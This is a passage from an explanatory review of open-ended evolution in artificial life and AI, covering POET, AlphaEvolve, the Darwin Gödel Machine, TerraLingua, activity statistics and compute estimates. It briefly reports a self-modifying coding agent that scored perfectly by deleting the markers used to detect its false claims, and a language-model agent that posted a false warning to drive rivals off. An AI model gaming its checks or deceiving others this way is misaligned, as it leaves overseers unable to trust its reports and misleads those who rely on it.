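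The researchers attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to learn. They again trained networks directly on a sample of courses, this time 15 from five runs, and added a standard reinforcement learning method to the comparison. Both methods could solve courses from early in a run but did much worse than POET on courses from the middle and end.

### What limits POET

Wang and colleagues expected even Enhanced POET's count to flatten eventually, because the walker would run out of new courses it could physically cross. They attribute this limit to the simplicity of the world and consider the algorithm itself arguably unbounded. Nobody can check this without a richer world, but their point about the world has some support, because changing the landscapes, along with the other improvements, kept the count rising for at least three times as long as in the original version.

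A rising count does not mean that the walkers are becoming more intelligent. They tend to specialise in their own courses, so a run produces a collection of experts rather than one walker that can handle any course. The body and the number of neurons in the controller never change. The reward is always for crossing the course efficiently, so a walker would gain nothing from planning a week ahead or understanding another walker.

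The 2019 paper recognises this problem in other systems. It argues that coevolution with a fixed task, such as beating an opponent at Go, will never produce an AI that can write poetry and invent mathematics. It suggests that POET should eventually evolve the reward as well as the terrain.

### AI-generating algorithms

Clune, a senior author of both POET papers, proposed a much larger plan in *AI-GAs* (2019). An AI-generating algorithm would start from simple conditions and produce general AI largely by itself. Clune contrasted this with the usual approach, in which researchers design the components of intelligence one at a time and must then work out how to combine them.

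He planned to automate the design of neural networks, the design of their learning algorithms, and the creation of their training environments. NEAT is an early example of automated network design, and POET of automated environment creation. A successful system would need all three parts, since better environments are of little use to a network too small to benefit from them.

Clune's main argument was that learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning as computing power has grown. He also pointed to evolution on Earth as proof that such a process can produce general intelligence, though the observation selection effect weakens this argument, as it does Chalmers's.

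AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in 2023, is closer to Clune's goal than POET's walkers. As Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) describe in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, AdA learned in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks, and the training system prioritized the tasks from which AdA could learn the most. It learned to solve a growing range of unfamiliar tasks, either immediately or after a few attempts. But after about a month of training, the growth in its abilities began to level off, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the network.

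AdA learned through reinforcement learning instead of evolution, so this kind of plateau is not specific to evolutionary methods. AdA, too, chose its own training problems and reached limits that its designers had set.

### Language models as a source of mutations

Ray designed a special machine language so that Tierra's programs could survive random changes. A language model can instead work with ordinary code and suggest changes that a programmer might plausibly make. Hughes and colleagues point out that an evolutionary system can use such models to vary existing programs or texts. The models can also help choose between the results, because they have learned human ideas of what is interesting.

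Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models for the first of these jobs. The user provides a starting program and code that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve keeps earlier programs in a database partly inspired by MAP-Elites. It shows some of them to Gemini models, asks for changes, tests the new programs and stores the good ones.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. Evolution contributed to these results, which were worse when the researchers removed the database and had the models work from the original program every time. They were also worse when the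 researchers used only a smaller language model.

In November 2025, a group that included the mathematician Terence Tao reported testing AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It again matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved several. People chose these problems and wrote the scoring code, so AlphaEvolve is closer to very good evolutionary computation than to a digital ecosystem. Its score on a problem may level off because it has found the best possible answer, and a person then has to give it another problem.

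### Programs that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues described in the same month as AlphaEvolve, evolves coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read files, edit code and run tests. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent examines a record of its failures and rewrites part of its own code. The new version enters the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

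Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a test that covers several programming languages. The agents evolved better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to compare several attempts at a solution. They improved less when the researchers kept only the latest agent instead of an archive. They also improved less when the researchers used a fixed program to modify the agents instead of letting the agents modify themselves, so the agents were getting better at making improvements.

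As with Sims's creatures, evolution exploited the scoring. The researchers gave one lineage the task of reducing cases in which the model falsely claimed to have run a tool. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

Evolution improved the software around the language model, but the model's weights stayed the same. There must be a limit to how much changes to the software can improve performance while the model is fixed, and eighty rounds are too few to show where that limit is.

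The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor from October 2025, changes how the system chooses parents. Its developers found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how well its descendants would do, so they judged agents by their descendants' results instead. This produced better agents with less computing, which supports Lehman and Stanley's objection to selecting whatever currently looks best. But the new measure still depends on benchmark scores, so an agent gets no credit if its descendants would excel at something else.

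### A world of language-model agents

*TerraLingua*, published in March 2026, describes a world that looks more like Polyworld. Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, where they must find food to survive. They can move, reproduce, send messages, and give energy to their neighbours or steal it. They can also write notes that remain after they die and that other agents can read, edit, carry away or destroy. Each agent lives for at most 100 time steps. The same language model, a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, makes every agent's decisions.

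The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps. Many populations died out early:

| Version | Average length of run (steps) | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No guidance on what to aim for | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Encouraged to be creative | 108 | 9.62 |
| Memory of the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundant food and memory of the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |
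| Agents cannot read notes | 2,251 | 3.29 |

The agents encouraged to be creative wrote a great deal but neglected to eat and reproduce. Populations with a longer memory died out sooner than those in the standard version, even when food was plentiful. *TerraLingua* suggests that the extra information overloaded the agents.

The notes included maps of food, rules for sharing energy and guides that divided up work. In one run, some agents ordered everyone to report to a command hub, and others responded with manifestos for independence. One agent posted a false warning that there was little food in the south, after reasoning that this would keep rivals away. When agents could not read notes, they formed more groups, which were less cohesive and divided up work less.

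Another language model, Claude, scored each note from 0 to 5 for novelty compared with all earlier notes in the run. Most notes scored 0, and in the standard version only 0.4% scored above 3. The scoring was not particularly strict. "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 at the start of one run, and a note saying "I will not be forgotten" scored 4 at step 369.

*TerraLingua* nevertheless concludes that the standard version supports open-ended cultural evolution, because agents kept building on earlier notes. Claude also traced which notes had influenced which, and the longest chains in the standard version had an average depth of 175. Notes in this version averaged 0.68 on a measure of complexity that combined vocabulary, grammar and predictability, compared with 0.60 when agents could not read notes.

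This is weaker evidence of accumulation than it sounds. A list of food locations that agents update 175 times would also form a long chain. The complexity scores are averages over whole runs, so they show that the versions differ, but not that notes kept becoming more complex during a run. These figures therefore do not settle whether progress levelled off.

Biological evolution in this world could change only the agents' personality traits, such as openness and dominance, which offspring inherited as a set of numbers with random changes. Every agent used the same underlying model, and its weights never changed, so selection could not have made the model more intelligent however long a run lasted.

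### Is open-endedness essential for superhuman AI?

Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. They call a system open-ended if an observer who tries to predict what it will produce next finds its products both novel and learnable.

A system is novel if, for an observer who stops learning at any point, less predictable products always lie further ahead. It is learnable if seeing more of its past products makes later ones easier to predict. These invented prediction errors meet both conditions:

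| Products the observer has seen | Error for the 10th product | Error for the 20th | Error for the 30th |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| First 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| First 9 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Novelty means that the errors increase from left to right, and learnability means that they decrease from top to bottom. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because an observer eventually learns everything there is to know about the static. If the television keeps switching to unrelated kinds of static, it fails the learnability condition, because watching earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

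By this definition, AlphaGo was open-ended during its training, because it kept discovering strategies that surprised expert players and that they could learn from. But it could only play Go. Hughes and colleagues consider existing language models general but not open-ended. They propose using language models to guide an open-ended search towards discoveries that matter to people.

Their argument for the main claim starts from the definition of a superhuman intelligence as one that can do a wide range of tasks better than any person. People and societies gain knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a superhuman intelligence must be capable of it too. This is almost true by definition if discovery is one of the tasks, because an AI that could never discover anything new would be worse than people at science.

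However, an AI that can keep making discoveries need not come from an open-ended process. Engineers might train a model in some other way until it could do original research, and it would become open-ended only then. Hughes and colleagues think that training on ever larger fixed datasets is unlikely to achieve this, and that a system will have to test ideas against evidence and choose what to learn from. This is a plausible prediction about machine learning, but it does not follow from their definition. It also does not give evolution a special role, because the definition deliberately covers systems that do not evolve.

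Whether products are learnable also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a mouse looking at a series of aircraft designs, which are new to the mouse but beyond what it can learn to understand. People might be in the same position with a sufficiently advanced AI. It would then be superhuman but not open-ended from a human perspective, unless it made its discoveries understandable to us. Hughes and colleagues want AI to do this for safety, which is a reason to build it that way but doesn't show that every superhuman AI will do it.

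In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) also object that a system can keep producing novel, learnable strategies without getting better at anything. They instead ask how much information about its environment an agent needs to earn a given reward. They call an environment open-ended if an agent can improve indefinitely in a way that requires useful information at a steady rate.

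Most standard problems of choosing between uncertain options fail this test, including some with infinitely many options. Zhu and Van Roy constructed one that passes. It is essentially an endless row of switches, each of which changes the reward by a fixed but unknown amount. The amounts come from a bell curve centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about one switch in six is worth turning on. An agent can always earn more, but only by finding out about more switches.

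This environment is also monotonous. An agent could keep learning about switches forever without ever needing a new kind of ability, so passing the test does not imply progress towards general intelligence either.

### What language models contribute from the start

Like the evolution strategies that tuned language models, AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and TerraLingua start from models that had already learned from human writing. When a Gemini model suggests a change to an algorithm, it draws on decades of published mathematics and computer science, whereas mutations in natural evolution have no such source. If one of these systems eventually produced a superhuman AI, it would show what evolutionary search can do with the help of human knowledge, but it would be little evidence of whether evolution could have produced one without any minds to learn from.

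Failures would be equally hard to interpret. If the Darwin Gödel Machine stopped improving, the reason might be the fixed language model, the benchmark or the cost of testing each agent, none of which was an obstacle for early animals.

The problem is clearest in TerraLingua, whose agents introduced themselves and offered to cooperate from the first time step. The evolution of language would be an astonishing result in an ordinary artificial-life world, but these agents started with language. *TerraLingua* links their cooperativeness to training that makes language models behave well towards people. Claude, which judged the novelty of the notes, had also learned from human writing, so human ideas influenced the measurement as well as the behaviour.

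POET is better evidence about unaided evolution, because its walkers started with random weights and had no human examples to copy. Its designers still supplied the body, the reward and the rules for making new courses, and the walkers learned only ways to cross a landscape.

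## How open-endedness is measured and what the measurements show

Researchers measured progress in POET by counting solved courses, and in TerraLingua by having a language model score notes. Neither method would work for Tierra or for life on Earth. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) proposed statistics that apply to all four systems, because the statistics require only a record of when each part of an evolving system appeared and disappeared.

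### Evolutionary activity

The researcher first decides what to count as a component, which could be a gene, a whole genotype or a family of species. Components that selection favours should last, so each one gets a counter, called its evolutionary activity. The counter goes up by 1 in every time step in which the component exists, and drops to 0 if it dies out. If aᵢ is the activity of component *i* and *D* is the diversity, meaning the number of components that currently exist, then

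total activity = Σ aᵢ

mean activity = total activity / D

new activity = (1/D) Σ aᵢ, counting only components with a₀ ≤ aᵢ ≤ a₁

The lower limit a₀ is roughly the age beyond which a component's survival is probably not due to luck alone. The upper limit a₁ is slightly higher, so a component counts as new only for a short time.

Suppose component A exists from the first step onwards, B exists only in steps 2 and 3, and C appears in step 4. If a₀ and a₁ are both 3, the statistics are:

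| Step | A | B | C | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | – | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

A and C each add to new activity once, when they reach age 3. B never does, because it dies out at age 2.

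Bedau and colleagues sorted evolving systems into three classes by the long-term behaviour of these numbers:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2. Bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3. Unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded |

A statistic is unbounded if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time. No finite run can prove this, so researchers judge by the trend.

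### Shadow runs, Echo and the fossil record

Components can also persist without being useful. If there are no mutations, for example, a single genotype can last forever, and its activity rises by 1 in every step even though nothing is evolving. Bedau and colleagues therefore compared each run with a neutral shadow, a run with the same timing of births and deaths but no natural selection, like Yaeger's drift runs in Polyworld. They set a₀ and a₁ on either side of the activity level that was equally common in both runs, and subtracted the shadow's activity from the real run's.

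They tested Echo, a model by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents collect resources and fight, trade or mate depending on the letters in their genotypes. With very high or very low mutation rates, Echo did no better than its shadow, which put it in class 1. With moderate mutation, frequent interactions and a fairly high tax on resources, selection preserved genotypes for longer than chance would. But the number of genotypes did not keep growing, so Echo reached only class 2.

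The comparison used two fossil databases, one with 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and one with 3,358 families of marine animals. Since the Cambrian, the number of families has grown despite mass extinctions, new families have kept appearing, and mean activity has stayed bounded. These trends put life on Earth in class 3.

Bedau and colleagues did not run a shadow for the fossils. They argued that a badly adapted family would probably have died out before leaving any trace, so the fossil record had already filtered out the effects of chance. That is plausible, but they assumed for fossils what they had tested for Echo. They also acknowledge that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity. The comparison is still suggestive, but it is between families of species and the genotypes of a small simulated population, and they note that a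 system can belong to different classes at different levels.

### Models built to pass

Maley responded in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* by looking for the simplest models that would pass. His worlds were grids of 256 by 256 squares, each with room for one species. In the simplest model, species spread into empty squares and mutated without selection, and diversity rose steadily until he stopped the run. Growing diversity alone is therefore weak evidence of adaptation, which makes the lack of a shadow for the fossils a bigger problem.

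In a later model, every square of a grid contained a host with a fixed string of 32 bits. Parasite species spread across the grid, and a parasite could take over a neighbouring square if it matched the host there at least as well as the resident parasite did. Diversity and mean activity grew, and new activity stayed positive. Maley concluded that the model technically passed the test, but he didn't think anyone would accept it as open-ended, because its niches were set from outside and its products would never surprise anybody.

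Alastair Channon later denied that the model had passed, because its new activity was lower than its shadow's, although Maley expected it to overtake the shadow in a longer run. Channon also objected that Maley had examined only the early growth of his models. Maley had stopped them before they filled up because he thought life on Earth was still growing too, with most of the sun's energy unused. Diversity on Earth cannot grow forever either, because the planet has a finite number of molecules.

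Maley also let the hosts evolve defences. Each successful host or parasite soon became obsolete as its opponents adapted, so components lasted for less time on average than in the shadow. A test based on persistence can therefore underestimate even rapid adaptation in an arms race.

### Geb

Channon's own candidate, Geb, is a grid of 20 by 20 squares with at most one agent in each. It has no food or fitness function. An agent can turn, move forward, kill the agent in front of it or reproduce with it. A neural network controls these actions, taking its inputs from the outputs of nearby agents' networks. All selection is biotic, since an agent's success depends only on what it and the other agents do.

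The genotype is a string of bits that encodes rules for growing the network. A rule might replace one neuron with two and specify the links between them. Every run starts with agents whose genotype is a single 0, and recombination can add or remove one bit at a time.

In every run, the first species to dominate turned in circles while trying to kill and mate. Its members picked up signals from one another's networks, which kept them moving. Other agents then evolved to use the same signals to turn towards a circling agent and hold their direction while attacking it. More species seemed to follow, but Channon could not work out what most of the later networks did.

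*Passing the ALife test* (Channon, 2001) reported that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to show unbounded activity. Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* gives a fuller account. Its components are the main parts of the growth rules that agents actually use. A typical run lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million births. Total and mean activity rose much faster than in the shadow, and new activity stayed positive. Three of the 20 runs went wrong, two because the population almost died out and one because a harmful mutation took over.

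Total activity grows in both Geb and the fossil record, so both count as unbounded, but it grows for different reasons. In the fossil record, the number of families grows while mean activity stays bounded. Geb has at most 400 agents with small networks, which limits its number of components, and its total activity grows because the average component keeps getting older. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this possibility in a footnote but had never observed it. Geb therefore passed the test without reproducing the growth in diversity seen in the fossils.

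### A stricter test

Channon then found two weaknesses in the test. The shadow starts identical to the real population but drifts away from it, and after millions of steps it no longer shows what chance would do to the real population. The mean activity can also mislead. If one component has lasted a million steps and nine others have each existed for fewer than ten, the mean is over 100,000 and will keep rising as long as the old component survives, but the median is below ten.

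He therefore replaced the shadow with a fresh copy of the real population after every 1,000 steps, and compared the two before the next replacement:

change in activity = (1 if the component exists in the real run) − (1 if it exists in the shadow)

A component that is present at 100 of these comparisons in the real run but only 70 in the shadow has an activity of 30. A component that survives just as well without selection has an activity near zero. Chance should lower a useless component's activity as often as it raises it, and no component's activity fell as low as −30 in any of the 20 new runs, so Channon treated 30 as the threshold for a real adaptation.

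Geb passed this version too, and its median activity kept rising. Five runs failed, three because the population effectively died out and two because the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon blames the small populations.

To see whether the revised test was too easy, Stout and Spector tried to pass it with systems they described as "intuitively unlife-like". According to Channon, all their attempts failed. With simple fitness functions, they found a trade-off between producing innovations and keeping them. A fitness function that achieved both would have to keep changing so that new adaptations were always needed, without making the old ones useless. Their result shows that passing takes more than a constant supply of novelty, though someone might still find a trivial system that passes.

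### Novelty, complexity and adaptation in DISHTINY

Neither version of the activity test measures complexity. Channon prefers to leave it out of the definition of open-endedness, since otherwise nobody could ask whether open-ended evolution causes complexity to grow. *The MODES Toolbox*, by Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, separately measures four widely accepted signs of open-endedness: change, novelty, complexity and ecology. For example, a population that alternates between two forms keeps changing but soon stops producing anything novel. The toolbox measures complexity by how much of a genotype contributes to fitness, and ecology by the variety of organisms that coexist.

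Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024), in *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, applied a similar approach to DISHTINY, a simulation of the evolution of multicellular bodies. Cells live on a grid of 120 by 120 squares, collect a resource and use it to reproduce. An offspring can stay in its parent's group or start a new one. Cells in larger groups collect more, up to 12 members, beyond which the group incurs a growing penalty. Cells can also share resources, send messages and destroy themselves.

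The researchers evolved 40 populations and chose one with an unusual, asymmetrical body shape. The case therefore shows what can happen in DISHTINY, but not how often. It ran for 101 periods of three hours each, and at the end of each period they took the most common program from one lineage and examined it in several ways:

- For novelty, they sorted the bodies it grew into ten shapes.
- For adaptation, they matched it 20 times against the previous period's population, and counted a gain if it ended up in the majority at least 18 times.
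- For complexity, they disabled its instructions one at a time and counted those whose loss changed its fitness.

These measures often disagreed:

| Period | New body shape | Instructions that affected fitness | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Larger, symmetrical groups | rose from 25 to 43 | higher in some tests |
| 15 | Horizontal bars | 31 | higher in all tests |
| 45 | Bars with a later spurt of vertical growth | rose from 39 to 42 | higher in all tests |

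The horizontal bars probably descended from an earlier form rather than from the symmetrical groups, so complexity may have increased there too, from 25 to 31. At the same time, the number of distinct signals and outputs that the cells benefited from using rose from 6 to 17. Between periods 16 and 36, the number of instructions that mattered rose from 27 to 46 while the body shape stayed the same. That number fell from more than 30 to fewer than 10 as a later shape appeared, but one organism with this shape was fitter than its predecessors in every test.

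Of the 100 comparisons between successive periods, 57 showed a gain in fitness, 23 showed no clear difference and 20 showed a loss. Some losses arose because the researchers had tested the population without the other lineage in the world. In four periods, the population did worse than its predecessors without that lineage but better with it.

The number of instructions that mattered peaked at 48 around period 39 and then declined, while the genome eventually grew to about 1,500 instructions. As in Standish's measurements of Tierra, longer genomes did not mean greater complexity. Moreno and colleagues think part of the decline may come from the test, because later programs ran more slowly, which left less time for differences in fitness to appear.

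### How little is needed for growth

*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews a family of models that reduce evolution to very simple rules. The models score structures of any size using a hash function, which turns any data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. Larger structures can take vastly more forms, so there are always more possibilities to try.

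In the current version, every square of a grid is either empty or contains one of 1,000 types, and occupied squares that touch form a single structure. The program picks two occupied squares at random and compares the structures they belong to. The higher-scoring structure copies itself over the other, with some deaths and mutations.

Horiguchi and Sayama report that complexity, by which they mean size, grows without bound in this model. But in their longer runs of 20,000 steps, on grids up to about 300 squares wide, structures stayed at two or three squares on average, so complexity did not grow even by this generous measure. The number of different patterns that had reproduced did keep rising.

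On grids 320 to 400 squares wide, at least half of the runs had runaway growth, and the largest structures reached tens of thousands of squares. This had little to do with better scores, since average scores tended to fall as average sizes rose. Because the program picks squares rather than structures, a structure of size *s* among *N* occupied squares takes part in a contest with a probability of

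1 − (1 − s/N)²

If 1,000 squares are occupied, a 50-square structure takes part in nearly 10% of contests and a two-square structure in only 0.4%, so large structures get far more chances to copy themselves.

In the smaller worlds, the edges of the grid had prevented runaway growth by cutting off part of any structure that grew across them. When the researchers joined opposite edges so that the grid had no boundary, it occurred in 29 of 30 runs, including on grids only 200 squares wide. In each case a single structure grew to fill about 65% of the grid.

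They also varied how the winner of each contest was decided. Evolution explored more patterns when the winner sometimes depended on the particular pair competing, as in rock-paper-scissors, but when it always did, structures stayed small and no type became dominant.

These results show that novelty and growth in size require very little. Horiguchi and Sayama acknowledge that size is only a rough proxy for complexity. A hash function also gives similar structures unrelated scores, so finding a high-scoring structure doesn't help find better ones. The score therefore provides no stepping stones like those that led to the hardest logic function in Avida.

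### What passing a test shows

Whether a system counts as a failure depends partly on how it is measured. In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026) filled a grid with tiny neural networks that copied themselves into neighbouring squares with mutations. Settings that made the squares' visible states more diverse made the networks less diverse, and vice versa. One existing measure of diversity stayed near its maximum even when a single type had taken over.

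The choice of components also matters. At the 2015 workshop in York, which Taylor and colleagues describe, David Ackley objected that researchers who choose components in advance cannot detect the evolution of a new kind of individual, such as the first multicellular organisms. Bedau and colleagues had recognised this weakness but expected such a change to show up indirectly. For example, the origin of multicellular life would have caused a burst of activity among cell types. They saw nothing like this in Echo.

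Some failures do not depend on the test, however. At the same workshop, Channon said that Geb's behaviours become harder to observe as a run goes on, and that nobody had conclusively shown a long sequence of evolved behaviours in any system. Geb's statistics show that selection keeps preserving new growth rules, but not what the rules are good for. Its networks have at most 20 neurons, all their links have the same strength, and agents cannot learn during their lives. Activity might keep rising for a very long time within those limits without any agent becoming much more capable.

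Even the fossil result does not depend on intelligence. Humans belong to one of the 7,111 families in the larger database. Without that family, the graphs of diversity and activity would look almost the same, and life on Earth would still be in class 3.

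## Whether the simulations were too small

Life on Earth has had far more room and time than any simulated world, so the plateaus in artificial evolution might only show that the worlds were small. Most of the systems Taylor reviewed in 2014 had populations of a few hundred or at most a few thousand. The largest, in Avida, was about 12,000. He cites surveys suggesting that a wild species typically needs about 5,000 members to survive. Food chains need more individuals than that, because each predator depends on many prey. Taylor cautioned that figures from biology may not apply to software, but he took these as a warning.

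### Counting creatures

Shulman and Bostrom quote a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. The lower figure must leave out microbes, because about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells are alive today. In 2023 Peter Crockford and colleagues estimated that between 10³⁹ and 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived, near the top of Baum's range.

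Simulations come nowhere near this:

| System | Alive at once | Births |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures, one run | 300 | up to 30,000 |
| Polyworld, one of Yaeger's runs | 90 to 300 | up to about 10⁵ |
| Avida, one population in the EQU experiment | 3,600 | about 6 × 10⁷ |
| Geb, a typical run | up to 400 | about 6 × 10⁸ |
| All cells on Earth | more than 10³⁰ | 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ |

Baum used his estimate to argue that evolution could not have produced humans by brute force, since even 10⁴⁰ creatures would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes. Barricelli's thousand genes with two states each have about 10³⁰¹ combinations. A large number of births therefore helps only if useful genomes lie within reach of one another.

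The table also compares bacteria with programs of 50 instructions, which are much simpler. *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* (Moreno, Yang and colleagues, 2024) makes a fairer comparison, between Avida and Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli*. Each of Lenski's flasks has an effective population of about 30 million bacteria, which double about six times a day. Avida, on one processor, runs 10,000 programs for about 20,000 generations a day. Avida therefore produces about as many offspring a day as one of the flasks, roughly 200 million, but nobody expects animals to evolve in a flask of bacteria.

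Newer hardware is much faster. Moreno and colleagues ran a simple evolutionary system on a chip the size of a dinner plate, with 850,000 processors. It reached a million generations a minute with up to 16 million agents, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ births a day. At this rate, 10³⁹ births would still take about 10²⁰ years. But in one year the chip would produce about 8 × 10¹⁸ agents, almost as many as the 10¹⁹ insects that Shulman and Bostrom take to be alive at any time.

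The agents in that test were far too simple to have anything like an insect's brain, so simulating as many agents as there have been insects would not repeat insect evolution. Comparing the two by number of births is fair only when each birth tests something of similar complexity.

### The computing needed to repeat evolution

Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons instead of creatures to estimate how much computing it would take to simulate every nervous system in Earth's history. If brains are what matters for AI, a designer could skip the billions of years in which cells evolved their chemistry.

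Their calculation starts with 10¹⁹ insects. They gave each one 10⁵ neurons, about as many as a fruit fly has, which is deliberately high because most small insects may have only a few thousand. This makes 10²⁴ neurons, and they added a factor of ten for all other animals. The simulation has to cover a billion years in one year, so it must run a billion times faster than life. If simulating one neuron in real time takes *c* floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), the computer needs

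10²⁵ neurons × *c* × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ × *c* FLOPS

A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, which gives the total number of operations (FLOP):

| How the simulation treats neurons | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS needed for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple individual neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
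| Realistic electrical activity | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many separate compartments in each neuron | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end seems to be a thousand times too low. A total of 10³¹ would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes. They also say that a century of progress at the usual rate, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, would not close the gap from the fastest computer of the time, which ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS. A century at that rate would multiply its speed by almost 10¹⁵, bringing it very nearly to 10³¹ but leaving it well short of 10³⁴.

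Total FLOP is the better unit for comparison with today's AI, because a slower computer can do the same work by running for longer. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The least demanding simulation in the table would need about 600 trillion times as much, and the most detailed one nearly 10²⁵ times as much. Newer models have probably used more than Grok 4, but ten or a hundred times more would make little difference to a gap this large.

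These figures leave out bodies and environments. Natural evolution already had a physically realistic world, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, but a simulation would have to calculate one. In Sims's system, simulating physics took more computing than everything else combined.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020, in a draft report on AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She compared the computing that might be needed to train a transformative AI with several biological quantities, called anchors. Her evolution anchor is the computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons appeared, which she estimated at a median of about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She estimated that all the nervous systems alive at one time perform roughly 10²⁵ FLOPS. This is one FLOPS per neuron, using Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 10²⁵ neurons, so her total agrees with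 the corrected low end of their range.

This anchor isn't a strict upper bound on the computing needed for human-level AI, though people often use it as a generous one. If most planets like ours never produce intelligence, repeating Earth's history once would probably fail, and a researcher might have to simulate many planets to get one success. The count also leaves out evolution before the first neurons, and Baum argued that some important progress came then, because the organisation of the genome makes later evolution more effective.

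Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that totals like these are weak evidence about AI in either direction, because an engineered system will not use computation the way biology did. His objection is a serious problem for predicting when AI will arrive, but it matters less for judging artificial life, where the question is whether anyone has run a process comparable to evolution on Earth, and by this measure nobody has come close.

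### What a designer could leave out

A designer would not have to copy all of natural evolution. Shulman and Bostrom mention that much of natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems, and that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Evolution can also get stuck where a person would see a way forward. A designer could give the population a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests, and might be able to judge a brain without simulating its whole life.

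They could not estimate how much computing this would save, and wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The answer depends almost entirely on which of these is right. If the savings were 10 orders of magnitude, the least demanding simulation would still need about 60,000 times as much computing as Grok 4's training. If they were 25, a single modern AI chip could run that simulation in about half a minute, and even the most detailed simulation would need no more computing than Grok 4's training did.

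One possible saving is easier to work out. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, or at most 10¹⁸ human neurons in total. Suppose a designer somehow had a simulated ape and needed to repeat only the last two million years. At one FLOPS per neuron, that would take up to

10¹⁸ × 6 × 10¹³ seconds = 6 × 10³¹ FLOP

This is ten orders of magnitude less compute than the least demanding full simulation would need, though still about 100,000 times as much as Grok 4 used. The figure is lower because the simulation starts with an animal that already has most of the abilities in question, and nobody knows how to program such an animal.

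Most of the proposed ways to reduce the computation needed would also make a run weaker evidence about whether evolution finds intelligence without help. For example, graded tests of intelligence, like Avida's rewards for simpler logic functions, could be a good way to build AI, but they would guide evolution toward intelligence.

### Larger populations in Avida

All these estimates assume that more evolution gives better results. Experimenters can test this directly by running the same world at different sizes.

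In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations of Digital Organisms*, LaBar and Adami (2016) evolved Avida populations of 10 to 10,000 programs for 250,000 generations, with 100 populations of each size. The ancestor had 15 instructions and could only copy itself. At the end, they counted how many rewarded logic functions the programs could perform.

The smallest populations evolved the most functions. Populations of ten evolved a median of four, those of 1,000 and 10,000 a median of one, and the sizes in between a median of zero. Populations of 10,000 did worse even though they had a thousand times as many births as populations of ten over the same number of generations.

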